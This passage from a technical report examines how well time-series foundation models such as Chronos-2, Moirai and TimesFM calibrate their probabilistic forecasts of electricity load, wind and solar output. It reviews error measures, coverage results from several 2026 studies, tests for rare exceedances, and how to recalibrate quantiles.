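- **Pooled error.** For each level, average the coverage over all lead times, subtract the stated level and drop the sign. Then average over the levels.
- **Error by lead time.** For each level and lead time, subtract the stated level from the coverage and drop the sign. Then average over levels and lead times.
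- **Conditional error.** Within each lead time, compare forecasts that predicted similar values for the quantile, and measure how far their coverage is from the stated level. Then average as before.

In the example, the pooled error is |8 − 8|/2 = 0 points and the error by lead time is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 points. The study proves that the pooled error never exceeds the error by lead time, which never exceeds the conditional error.

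A forecast that Gneiting and Resin call "unfocused" shows why the conditional error is needed. Suppose net load is always normal with a mean of 30,000 MW and a standard deviation of 800 MW. The model gives half of its probability to this correct distribution and half to a copy shifted by 800 MW, up or down at random each day. The PIT histogram is flat, but the 90% quantile is about 31,550 MW on upward days, when it covers 97% of outcomes, and about 30,750 MW on downward days, when it covers 83%. Sorting the forecasts by predicted value reveals these errors.

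The study estimates the conditional error by fitting a curve of coverage against the predicted value. The curve may rise or stay level but not fall, so it can detect forecasts that are too high when they are high and too low when they are low. It can miss the opposite pattern, which appears when a net load model underestimates the highest evening loads and the coverage of its upper quantiles falls as the predicted value rises. For grids, it is safer to divide the forecasts into five groups by predicted value and check the coverage in each.

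Even the conditional error can miss miscalibration. The forecaster who can't distinguish settled from unsettled days issues the same interval every day, so there are no different predicted values to compare. Only grouping the days by weather shows that the 90% interval covers nearly all outcomes on settled days but 80% on unsettled ones.

### Results for foundation models

The November 2026 study measured these errors for 14 foundation models on 55 datasets from GIFT-Eval, without training any of the models on those datasets. The table gives the average errors for seven of the models, in percentage points.

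| Model | Pooled | By lead time | Worst lead time | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| Original Chronos, Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 19.6 |

Pooling lead times understated the calibration error in 98% of the model-dataset combinations, and the error measured by lead time was 40% larger on average. The clearest case is a small version of Moirai on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle. Its coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled over the 48-hour horizon, leaving a pooled error of 0.8 points. Electricity demand also has strong daily cycles, so an operator who needs the 7 p.m. quantile shouldn't rely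 on a calibration figure for the whole day.

The conditional errors often occurred because high forecasts were too high and low forecasts were too low. When the same version of Moirai predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When a small version of the original Chronos predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the measured speeds exceeded its 90% quantile.

Sundial's 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. Sundial calculates its quantiles from 100 sampled paths, but increasing the number to 500 hardly changed the errors, so the paths must be too close together. On GIFT-Eval, Sundial's CRPS is still 44% lower than that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the previous cycle. A buyer who saw only this score would have no reason to suspect that the intervals are too narrow.

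Calibration was worse at longer horizons. On the 21 datasets with tasks of several lengths, the pooled error rose from 5.6 points for horizons of about 49 steps to 9.7 points for about 737 steps, and the error by lead time rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points.

Some of the measured error is noise. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 100 independent forecasts per lead time would show an average error by lead time of about 3.4 points. The study therefore tested the differences in coverage between lead times and found them significant in 86% of the combinations with at least 50 forecasts. In 69% of those combinations, coverage also varied significantly with the predicted value. If no model had such faults, about 5% of the combinations would have failed each test by chance. The differences are therefore mostly real, but the figures in the table somewhat overstate their size.

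### A more favourable comparison

Adler and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion a year earlier. They took the five foundation models from their output-head experiment, kept the original heads, and tested them on the same six datasets. As baselines, they used ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network they trained separately for each dataset.

On five of the six datasets, the foundation models' errors ranged from 1.2 to 7.7 points, and 20 of the 25 results were within 5 points. N-BEATS had errors of 6 to 12 points and ARIMA 13 to 20, because their intervals were too wide. On the sixth dataset, patents, every model was off by at least 15 points, and YingLong did slightly worse than both baselines. In these short-term tests, the foundation models were not generally overconfident or underconfident.

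The two sets of results are compatible because they mostly measure different things. Adler and colleagues' main figures are averages over lead times, as is the pooled error. In the later study, the pooled error for Chronos-Bolt and TiRex is also about 5 points. The larger errors appear only when that study separates the results by lead time or predicted value.

Adler and colleagues plotted the error by lead time, and on three datasets it stayed close to or below 5 points up to 64 steps ahead. But they moved the start of the forecast by one, four or eight steps at a time, so in hourly data each lead time includes several hours of the day, whose errors can cancel. In the Seattle example, each lead time corresponded to a fixed hour. The later study also covers far more datasets and includes Sundial and the original Chronos, which have the largest errors in the table.

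The evidence that the foundation models are better calibrated than the baselines is also weaker than it seems, because the ARIMA baseline seems to have been set up incorrectly. Adler and colleagues included a series of pure random noise, on which a correctly fitted ARIMA model should be almost perfectly calibrated. Their ARIMA model's intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, with an error of 12 points, compared with at most 1.2 for the foundation models. A grid operator with a well-tuned statistical model can't conclude from this comparison that a foundation model would be better calibrated.

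### Rare events

Reserve depends on high quantiles, which outcomes seldom exceed. Suppose an operator checks the 97.5% quantile for 7 p.m. over 30 days and finds one exceedance. A calibrated model gives at most one exceedance 83% of the time. A model with true coverage of only 90%, which leaves the operator short four times as often as planned, still gives at most one exceedance 18% of the time. A month of good results is therefore weak evidence that a model is calibrated.

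A year of data clearly separates the two models. The calibrated one should give about 9 exceedances, typically varying by about 3, and the other about 36, typically varying by about 6. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the true coverage is 96%, the expected count is 15, and a standard test on one year of data detects the fault only about half the time. A year of data is of little use for testing the 99.9% quantile. At a given clock hour, a calibrated model has no exceedances in 69% of years, and a model with five times the stated risk has none in 16%.

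### Correlated days

These calculations treat the days as independent, but a heatwave can push net load above the forecast for several evenings in a row, and five exceedances in one week may reflect a single misjudged weather system. If the correlation between exceedances is 0.3 from one day to the next and declines geometrically over longer gaps, 365 days contain about as much information as 365 × (1 − 0.3)/(1 + 0.3), or 197, independent days. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 122.

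Frequent updates inflate the apparent sample size even more. If a model forecasts tomorrow's 7 p.m. net load 24 times, one surprise can produce 24 exceedances. Adler and colleagues' test on online reviews contains 360,490 forecasts, but each covers 64 hours and starts at most eight hours after the previous one, so most outcomes count at least eight times.

Many formal tests of the PIT histogram assume independence. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that correlated errors can violate the assumptions of one such test, the Anderson–Darling test. It adds that the test is too strict in practice because it penalizes even slight deviations from perfect calibration. A more robust approach is to resample whole weeks or weather episodes instead of single days, recalculate the coverage each time and see how much it varies. The November 2026 study similarly resamples whole series.

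### Exceedance tests and tail-weighted scores

The simplest test of a high quantile compares the number of exceedances with the number expected. A second test checks whether exceedances cluster. In hour-ahead forecasts, an exceedance today should not change the chance of one tomorrow. In day-ahead forecasts, exceedances on consecutive evenings can be related even if the model is perfect, because a forecast issued at noon for tomorrow evening is made before this evening's outcome is known. Exceedances two evenings apart should still be unrelated.

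Testing each of 24 hours separately in each of four seasons takes 96 tests, and about five will fail at the usual 5% level even if the model is perfect. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2024) develops tests that cover several lead times and quantile levels together. These tests build on regressions that relate outcomes to predicted quantiles. If a quantile is correct, the fitted line has an intercept of zero and a slope of one.

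Exceedance counts don't measure the size of the shortfall. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) checks occurrence and severity separately. Suppose the threshold is 32,000 MW and the forecast probabilities of exceeding it add up to 12 days over a year. If net load exceeds it on 18 days, the occurrence ratio is 1.5, and the model understates the risk by a third. The severity check uses only those 18 days. It finds the quantile level of each outcome in that day's predictive distribution, conditional on net load exceeding 32,000 MW. These levels should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the shortfalls are larger than the model predicts.

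A forecast can pass the usual histogram test and still fail both of these, a point that *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) takes as its starting point. The results for t0 show how far the centre and the tail can differ. The report compares four models on 12 of the GIFT-Eval tasks:

| Model | Coverage of the 80% interval | Coverage of the 95% quantile | Coverage of the 99% quantile |
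|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | 79.8% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| t0-alpha, with added tails | 79.8% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| TiRex | 79.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Toto 1.0 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 74.4% | 94.7% | 98.4% |

Neither t0-alpha nor TiRex outputs a quantile above 90%. When a user requests the 99% quantile, their software returns the 90% quantile instead. An operator who used that value as the 99% quantile would run short about ten times as often as planned. Extending each tail with an exponential curve through its two outermost quantiles removed most of the error without retraining. Chronos-2, which learned the 99% quantile in training, has the most accurate upper tail and the least accurate 80% interval. Its CRPS on the full benchmark is slightly better than t0-alpha's, but the nine quantile levels used there don't measure the difference in the tails.

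The November 2026 study reports that the errors of the better models shrink towards the tails, but this is partly because the expected exceedance rates are smaller there too. Chronos-2's average error at the 99% level was 1.1 points, which is the error a quantile would have if outcomes exceeded it 2.1% of the time instead of the expected 1%. For high quantiles, the ratio of observed to expected exceedances is more informative than the difference in coverage.

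Scoring the model only on days when net load turned out to be extreme encourages forecasters to exaggerate, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains. Someone who predicts 33,000 MW every day will score very well on the few days that reach it, and the false alarms on the other days won't count.

Tail-weighted scores avoid this by putting the weight on the range of possible values instead of on the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

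∫ w(x)·(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below *x*, and the term 1{y ≤ x} is one if the outcome *y* was at or below *x* and zero otherwise. With w(x) set to one above 32,000 MW and zero below, the score ignores errors in the middle of the distribution. Every day still counts, and a forecast that gave a high probability to extreme net load gets a penalty if the evening turns out to be ordinary.

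Statisticians disagree about how much the weights help. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) reports that earlier simulations cast doubt on their advantage over ordinary scores, but finds them useful when only one range of outcomes matters. Allen and colleagues point out that no proper score, weighted or not, can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, because a forecast can be wrong beyond some very high threshold and still have an average score arbitrarily close to the best possible. Scores can therefore help an operator choose between models, but the operator still needs to check directly how often outcomes exceed high thresholds and by how much.

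### Which groups to test separately

Engineers should group forecasts by information that was available when the model issued them, such as the predicted weather or predicted net load. Grouping by outcome makes even a perfect model look miscalibrated. Suppose that net load at 7 p.m. has a standard deviation of 3,000 MW over the year and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 800 MW. Among the 5% of days with the highest actual net load, about 22% of outcomes exceed a correct 90% quantile, rather than the expected 10%, because those days include many upward surprises.

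If the model runs once a day, each lead time always falls at the same clock hour. Separating the effects of lead time and clock hour requires forecasts issued at different times of day. Small groups also contain too few exceedances to test high quantiles, so it makes sense to test these groups at the 80% or 90% level and combine several years of data for higher quantiles. The checklist in the table gives the expected number of exceedances for one clock hour and one forecast per day.

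| Group | How to form it | Days per year | Above the 90% quantile | Above the 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | every lead time that a decision uses | 365 | 36 | 9 |
| Hour of the day | every clock hour, especially the morning and evening ramps | 365 | 36 | 9 |
| Season | three months at a time | 91 | 9 | 2 |
| Weather type | predicted fronts, heatwaves or fog, perhaps 30 days each | 30 | 3 | fewer than 1 |
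| Peaks | the tenth of days with the highest predicted net load | 36 | 4 | about 1 |

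## What tests on electricity data have found

Most of the calibration results in the previous section come from other fields, such as traffic, sales and medicine. Five studies from 2026 tested transformers on electricity data, at scales from a street to a country. Their results sometimes conflict, largely because the studies differed in history length, weather inputs and forecast horizon.

### Two hundred feeders in Germany

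A low-voltage feeder is a cable that supplies a street or a small neighbourhood. In *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models*, Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) forecast the net load of 200 feeders in south-west Germany. The average feeder serves 36 homes and two or three businesses. Many homes have solar panels, so power sometimes flows back into the wider grid. Each forecast covered four days in 384 steps of 15 minutes, and most models received the previous two weeks of data. A new forecast started every four days for a year, which gave about 91 forecasts per feeder.

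Kaas and colleagues did not train the three foundation models, Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TabPFN-TS, on feeder data. These models can't have seen the feeders in pretraining, because the data appeared after the models. Kaas and colleagues trained the other models on the previous year's data from 160 of the feeders. Those models included the Temporal Fusion Transformer, PatchTST (a simpler transformer that reads the series in patches), a plain neural network and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The simplest baseline averaged the values from the same weekday in the last four weeks and used the lowest and highest of the four as its interval.

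The table gives the median over the 200 feeders. The last two columns count only the quarter-hours when demand or solar feed-in was high.

| Model | Average error | Width of 90% interval | Coverage | Coverage at demand peaks | Coverage at feed-in peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.8 kW | 16.3 kW | 90% | 79% | 86% |
| TabPFN-TS | 4.1 kW | 18.9 kW | 93% | 81% | 89% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 4.1 kW | 8.7 kW | 62% | 43% | 41% |
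| XGBoost with lagged inputs | 4.2 kW | 13.7 kW | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Plain neural network | 4.7 kW | 22.8 kW | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Same weekday, last four weeks | 5.3 kW | 11.6 kW | 58% | 49% | 52% |
| PatchTST | 5.6 kW | 17.6 kW | 81% | 62% | 46% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 5.8 kW | 18.0 kW | 80% | 69% | 35% |

Chronos-2 had the smallest errors and the coverage closest to 90%. XGBoost with recent values of net load as inputs had an average error within 9% of Chronos-2's. But its intervals were too narrow, and its pinball loss at the 5% and 95% levels was 12% higher than Chronos-2's. The plain neural network had good coverage only because its intervals were 39% wider than those of Chronos-2.

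The two transformers trained on the feeders had larger errors than a forecast that averaged the last four weeks. They seem to have learned little from the weather inputs. When their central forecasts predicted a feed-in peak, they were right 52% and 54% of the time, about the same as models that received no weather data (53 to 56%). Every other model with weather inputs was right at least 79% of the time. The poor results may reflect how these two transformers were set up, so they are weak evidence against training a transformer on local data.

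### How much the weather inputs helped

Kaas and colleagues also ran the three foundation models without covariates, which removed the weather and calendar inputs together. Chronos-2's average error rose by 25%, but its coverage fell only from 90% to 88% because its intervals became 12% wider, as a calibrated model's should when it has less information. Even without weather inputs, Chronos-2 had a slightly lower pinball loss than XGBoost had with them.

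Nearly all the extra error occurred around noon, which suggests that sunshine was the important input. Kaas and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 feeders by Haben and colleagues, in which adding temperature hardly improved the forecasts and sometimes made them worse.

The weather inputs were forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, even for the fourth day. They were more accurate than any an operator would have, because an operator forecasting on Monday has to use Monday's weather forecast for Thursday. With these inputs, Chronos-2's errors were about as large on the fourth day as on the first. Without them, its errors were visibly larger on the fourth day.

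*FETS Benchmark* used some of the same feeders but gave its models only weather forecasts that were already available when each net load forecast began. The models' errors did grow with the horizon. Leaving out the covariates raised Chronos-2's median error on grid data by 16%. The grid data also include medium-voltage grids and transmission lines, so the 16% isn't directly comparable with the 25% for the feeders.

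Coverage in operation could also be below 90%, because intervals based on nearly exact weather inputs leave out the error in a three-day-old forecast.

### Lower coverage at peaks

Kaas and colleagues count a quarter-hour as a peak if the average net load over an hour exceeds 40% of the feeder's highest absolute value. On the average feeder, demand peaks make up 16% of the year and feed-in peaks 2%. Every model had lower coverage at peaks than over the whole year.

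Much of this drop would occur even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, because selecting peaks by outcome favors times when net load exceeded the forecast. If net load and forecast errors were normally distributed, and the forecast explained 57% of the variance in net load, as Chronos-2's did on the median feeder, a perfectly calibrated 90% interval would cover about 79% of the highest 16% of outcomes. Chronos-2's actual coverage at demand peaks was also 79%. Real errors are not normally distributed and their spread varies over the day, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the 79% coverage is not evidence that Chronos-2's forecasts are overconfident at peaks.

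The effect is stronger for less accurate forecasts because more of the peaks are unexpected. Coverage at peaks therefore depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

### A measure of missed overloads

Network operators have to explain forecast quality to engineers and managers who don't work with pinball loss. For this purpose, Kaas and colleagues designed a measure based on the fuse that protects each feeder. A fuse tolerates a moderate overload for a long time and a severe one only briefly, so the measure needs both a time window and a threshold. The calculation has four steps:

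1. Choose the window and the threshold. The study uses one hour and 40% of the feeder's maximum, because loads that would melt the fuse are too rare to test.
2. Average the actual and the predicted net load over each rolling hour, and mark the quarter-hours in which each exceeds the threshold.
3. Count the hits (both exceed it), the false alarms (only the forecast does) and the misses (only the actual value does).
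4. Calculate precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and recall, the share of actual peaks that the forecast caught.

The paper's example is a day of 96 quarter-hours with 12 hits, 8 false alarms and 17 misses. Precision is 12/(12 + 8) = 0.60, so 40% of the alarms would have led to unnecessary action, such as limiting customers' heat pumps. Recall is 12/(12 + 17) = 0.41, so the operator would have missed 59% of the quarter-hours above the threshold. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.49.

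An operator can compare either the central forecast or a high quantile with the threshold. The table shows both for demand peaks.

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, central forecast | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Chronos-2, 95% quantile | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Chronos-Bolt, central forecast | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Chronos-Bolt, 95% quantile | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
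| XGBoost with lagged inputs, central forecast | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| XGBoost with lagged inputs, 95% quantile | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The average feeder has 5,470 quarter-hours of peak demand a year. At these rates, Chronos-2's central forecast misses about 1,560 of them and raises about 1,060 false alarms. Its 95% quantile misses about 100 but raises about 8,600 false alarms. The quantile is better if missing a peak quarter-hour does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm.

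The F1 score weights misses and false alarms equally, regardless of this cost ratio. With that weighting, Chronos-Bolt's 95% quantile scores higher than Chronos-2's despite far worse calibration, because its intervals are too narrow and so raise fewer alarms. Averaging the quarter-hourly quantiles also adds false alarms, because the mean of four 95% quantiles is usually above the 95% quantile of the hourly mean.

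### Why Chronos-Bolt's intervals were so narrow

Chronos-Bolt's average error was only 7% larger than Chronos-2's, but its coverage was 28 percentage points lower. This is partly because Kaas and colleagues needed the 5% and 95% quantiles, which are outside Chronos-Bolt's range. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) lists nine quantiles for the model, from 10% to 90%.

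If the software instead returned the nearest available quantiles, as it does for t0-alpha and TiRex, the supposed 90% interval was an 80% interval. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then have covered only 80% of outcomes, which would account for 10 of the 28 percentage points.

Median feedback probably explains much of the rest, since Chronos-Bolt needs six passes to forecast 384 steps and its predicted uncertainty shrinks after each one. Kaas and colleagues did not test either explanation. Coverage was still only 64% without the separate decision-tree model that adds weather data to Chronos-Bolt, so they ruled out that model as the cause.

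### Texas demand one day ahead

Chronos-Bolt did much better in Simeone's own test, which used hourly demand for the whole Texas grid from 2020 to 2024 and no weather data. For the calibration test, the models forecast the next 24 hours from the previous 512, about three weeks. Simeone also tested Prophet, a widely used statistical model that adds a trend and seasonal curves together. The coverage figures are for 90% intervals.

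| Model | Coverage | CRPS | How Simeone obtained the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 95% | 1,071 MW | normal curve fitted to 21 quantiles |
| Chronos-Bolt | 86% | 1,007 MW | normal curve fitted to nine quantiles |
| Moirai 2.0 | 71% | 1,125 MW | random draws from between the 5% and 95% levels |
| Prophet | 70% | 1,417 MW | Prophet's own intervals |
| Tiny Time Mixer | 100% | 1,917 MW | point forecast plus noise of 10% |

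The last column matters because Simeone's method changed some of the intervals. For Moirai 2.0, Simeone drew values only from between the 5% and 95% levels. The middle 90% of those draws runs from the 9.5% level to the 90.5% level, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have covered only 81% of outcomes. This explains about half of Moirai's shortfall in coverage. Simeone acknowledges that the restriction may have contributed to the result.

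Chronos-2 outputs its own 5% and 95% quantiles, but the test replaced them with those of a fitted normal curve, so the 95% coverage doesn't show how well the model's own interval would have done. For Chronos-Bolt, the normal curve supplied the tails that the model lacks, and the model forecast all 24 steps in one pass. Both differences from the feeder study should raise Chronos-Bolt's coverage, which was 24 points higher than in that study.

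Simeone's main design has only 21 test days, with seven forecasts in each of three periods. If all the errors within a day move together, chance alone would typically shift coverage by six or seven percentage points. The results for Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt are therefore compatible with correct 90% intervals, but Moirai's is not.

With 2,048 hours of history, SARIMA, a seasonal version of the classical ARIMA model, came close to the three transformers in average error. Its scaled error was 0.37, compared with 0.31 to 0.33 for the transformers, where 1 is the error of a forecast that repeats the previous week. With only one or two weeks of history, SARIMA was far worse than the transformers. Simeone did not calculate prediction intervals for it.

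### Ready-made models and models trained on the grid's data

Za'ter and Hodge, also using Texas data, judged zero-shot forecasts much less favourably. They forecast demand by zone, and wind and solar output by site, in five-minute steps. The table shows average day-ahead errors as a percentage of the peak.

| Model | Demand | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 7.8% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
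| TimesFM, trained further on a year of Texas data | 2.8% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, trained on the same year | 3.2% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network, trained on the same year | 3.8% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

TimesFM had the smallest errors of the zero-shot models, but its demand error was more than twice that of the trained Temporal Fusion Transformer. Za'ter and Hodge conclude that foundation models aren't ready for operational use without further training.

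The short history probably explains much of this result. The models' input covered at most two days, so it didn't include demand from the same weekday a week earlier. In Simeone's tests, Moirai 2.0's scaled error was 0.89 with two days of history, 0.42 with three weeks and 0.31 with 12 weeks. *FETS Benchmark* found that errors stopped falling at about 2,000 steps of history, or three weeks of quarter-hourly data. The Texas result therefore applies mainly to zero-shot models with very little history.

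Further training helped most when local data were scarce. With a fifth of the training year, TimesFM's demand error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. At solar sites not in the training data, the errors were 4.7% and 6.1%. A foundation model is therefore a sensible choice for a new solar farm, while a grid with long records gains less from one.

The probability forecasts also differed more for solar than for demand. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's CRPS was within 3% of the best model's for demand, but 14% higher for wind and 41% higher for solar. Za'ter and Hodge call the best model Chronos-Bolt, but they say it has 710 million parameters and samples one step at a time. Both details fit the original Chronos, so it's unclear which model produced the result. They show calibration only in plots, without coverage figures.

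The wind and solar results are also limited because the "actual" output in this dataset was calculated from weather data rather than metered. The test therefore leaves out real problems such as broken turbines and orders to reduce output.

### Wind, solar and prices in Europe

*FETS Benchmark* covers more kinds of electricity data than any of the other studies. It has 54 series, mostly European, and horizons of one to three days. It uses weather forecasts for the horizon that were issued at least nine hours before each test forecast began, which reproduces the delay operators face. The table gives the median root-mean-square error divided by the average absolute value of the series. The last column shows the better of two XGBoost versions.

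| Series | Chronos-2, history only | Chronos-2 with covariates | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National and industrial demand | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.508 |
| Electricity prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.462 |
| Grid flows and feeders | 0.441 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| Households | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.783 |
| Balancing energy | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Weather and calendar inputs reduced forecast error by 38% for wind and solar but hardly changed it for demand. In the Texas tests, weather inputs reduced wind and solar errors by only 6 to 11%. The difference could be due to whether Za'ter and Hodge gave their models forecasts of the coming weather or only past measurements, which they do not make clear.

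Chronos-2 did no better than XGBoost on households, where random behaviour dominates. No model produced useful forecasts of balancing energy, the power operators call on at short notice to correct imbalances, because typical errors were more than twice the average value.

The transformer design does not seem to be essential. TiRex-2, which is built on a recurrent network, had an overall median error of 0.474, compared with 0.472 for Chronos-2, a transformer. TiRex-2 was slightly better on wind and solar output, at 0.334.

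The price results in *FETS Benchmark* conflict with those of an earlier study it cites, by Hornek and colleagues. In that study, models trained for five European electricity markets beat every zero-shot model. Hornek and colleagues gave the foundation models no covariates, but Chronos-2 beat XGBoost on prices in *FETS Benchmark* even without them. The newer models, the different mix of prices or a weaker baseline could each explain the difference.

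XGBoost was a strong baseline for point forecasts. The team selected its inputs automatically, ran 250 tuning trials for each quantile and trained it on the full record of each series. The tree models were weaker baselines for probability forecasts. One XGBoost version gave the same value for every quantile, and the random forest's quantiles differed only because of its tuning. Chronos-2 ranked first on CRPS, but its lead over these models is little evidence of how it would compare with a well-built statistical forecast. The test period was also short, about 47 days for a quarter-hourly series.

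The benchmark also tested Chronos-2 after further training on each series separately, which raised its median error for demand from 0.038 to 0.140. The retrained model still had the lowest error in 18% of experiments, more than any other model, so the extra training greatly improved some forecasts while making others much worse. The benchmark suggests overfitting as one cause, and notes that the Chronos-2 documentation recommends such training only for collections of about a hundred series or more. Za'ter and Hodge, who saw large gains, trained on data from many sites.

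### Coverage in extreme weather

A model might be calibrated on ordinary days but fail in a heatwave, when errors are most expensive. Debnath and Mia (2026) designed a model for this problem in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*. They trained it to forecast demand on five grids (PJM, Texas, Germany, France and Great Britain) using hourly data from 2015 to 2020, and tested it on data from 2022 and 2023.

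A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, which allows for the limits of its training data. Debnath and Mia added random variation to the weights and attention scores of a PatchTST model and ran it 100 times for each forecast. The runs should differ more in weather that was rare in training than on a normal Tuesday, which widens the intervals. The model outputs seven quantiles from 5% to 95%, and a recalibration step learned from 2021 data then adjusts them.

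On PJM's day-ahead demand, the 90% intervals covered 90.4% of outcomes. Coverage stayed between 89.8% and 90.4% for horizons of one, two and seven days. Coverage was 89.6% in heatwaves and 90.1% in cold spells, compared with 64.7% and 67.2% for an LSTM. Debnath and Mia define a heatwave as at least three consecutive days with maximum temperatures in the top 5% for the month, and define a cold spell similarly. These events make up 6 to 10% of the test hours, or roughly 45 to 70 days per grid.

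This test groups hours by temperature rather than by demand, so it doesn't select for hours when demand was unexpectedly high, as the feeder study does by looking at peaks. That makes it a fairer test of calibration and helps explain why coverage fell at the feeders' peaks but not here.

Debnath and Mia report that their model's CRPS was 29.9% lower than the LSTM's, but they trained the LSTM to produce point forecasts. If errors are normal, a calibrated distribution has a CRPS 29.3% lower than its own median used as a point forecast. If they scored the LSTM as a point forecast, nearly all of their model's advantage could therefore come from including any reasonable estimate of uncertainty. Their model's improvement was 7.4% against an ensemble of five separately trained PatchTST models, which does produce a distribution.

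It's also hard to tell how much of the good coverage comes from the Bayesian design rather than the recalibration step. The paper presents the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as a stress test within the test data, but its own timetable places that month in the recalibration data. An independent test on another extreme season would be more useful than the paper's precise figures.

Simeone tested zero-shot models on the same storm. Chronos-2's scaled error rose from 0.33 in a normal summer to 0.88. Part of that error was unavoidable, because demand collapsed when the operator cut off customers, which no demand model could have predicted from past data. Public holidays were almost as difficult, with an error of 0.86. Operators know holiday dates in advance, and Chronos-2 can take them as inputs, but the test didn't supply them.

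### What recurs across the studies

Chronos-2 is the only foundation model with good evidence of calibration on electricity data from more than one study. Its coverage was 90% on the German feeders and 95% on Texas demand, though the second figure depends on a fitted curve. TabPFN-TS was also close to its target coverage on the feeders, but it took about 1.6 seconds per forecast, 20 times as long as Chronos-2. Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 gave accurate central forecasts, but their 90% intervals were too narrow. Neither model produces quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so an operator should judge them on their 80% intervals or add tails by another method.

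Of the simpler models, SARIMA performed nearly as well as the transformers on smooth, strongly seasonal demand with months of history. XGBoost matched them on very noisy series, such as demand from single households, because little of the variation was predictable. The transformers' advantage was largest for wind and solar output with good weather forecasts, and for sites with short records.

The same model's coverage can differ between studies for reasons that have little to do with electricity. Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained 62% of outcomes in one study, which needed six passes to cover the horizon and had no tail quantiles, and 86% in another, which needed one pass and took the tails from a normal curve. An operator reading a coverage figure should therefore check how the study obtained the interval, how many passes the horizon required, how old the weather forecasts were and whether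 the test grouped hours by outcome.

Two gaps matter for setting reserves. First, the coverage figures from Kaas and colleagues, Simeone, and Debnath and Mia are for intervals that end at the 95% quantile, well short of a 99.9% reserve target. These figures also combine both ends of the interval, but a supply shortage depends only on the upper end. Second, none of the five studies compares a zero-shot model that has weeks of history with a transformer trained from scratch on several years of a grid operator's own data. That comparison would be the most useful for a large operator that already has such records.

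## Correcting miscalibrated forecasts

An engineer who has measured a model's coverage can use the same record of forecasts and outcomes to correct future forecasts. The easiest correction changes only the quantiles' labels. Conformal prediction moves the quantiles by an amount based on past errors. Fine-tuning, which takes the most effort, changes the model itself.

### Relabelling the quantiles

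Suppose outcomes have stayed at or below a model's 90% quantile only 80% of the time. The engineer can treat that value as an 80% quantile and look for the 90% quantile at a higher stated level. Isotonic recalibration does this for all levels together:

1. Collect past forecasts and their outcomes from a period after the model's training data.
2. For each stated level, calculate the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile.
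3. If a share is lower than the one at the level below, replace both with their average. This never happens if the quantiles don't cross.
4. Connect the shares with straight lines to get a curve.
5. Find the stated level at which the curve reaches the target, and use that quantile of tomorrow's forecast.

The table applies this to the hour with a mean of 30,000 MW and a true standard deviation of 800 MW. The model's forecast has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 525 MW.

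| Stated level | Observed share | Tomorrow's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 30,442 MW |
| 90% | 80.0% | 30,673 MW |
| 95% | 86.0% | 30,864 MW |
| 99% | 93.7% | 31,222 MW |

The curve reaches 90% about halfway between the last two rows, at a stated level of 97.1%. The corrected 90% quantile is therefore 31,051 MW, close to the true value of 31,025 MW. But relabelling can't produce a 95% quantile, because outcomes exceed even the model's highest quantile 6.3% of the time. If the model's quantiles stopped at 90%, as Chronos-Bolt's do, the highest corrected quantile would be the 80% one.

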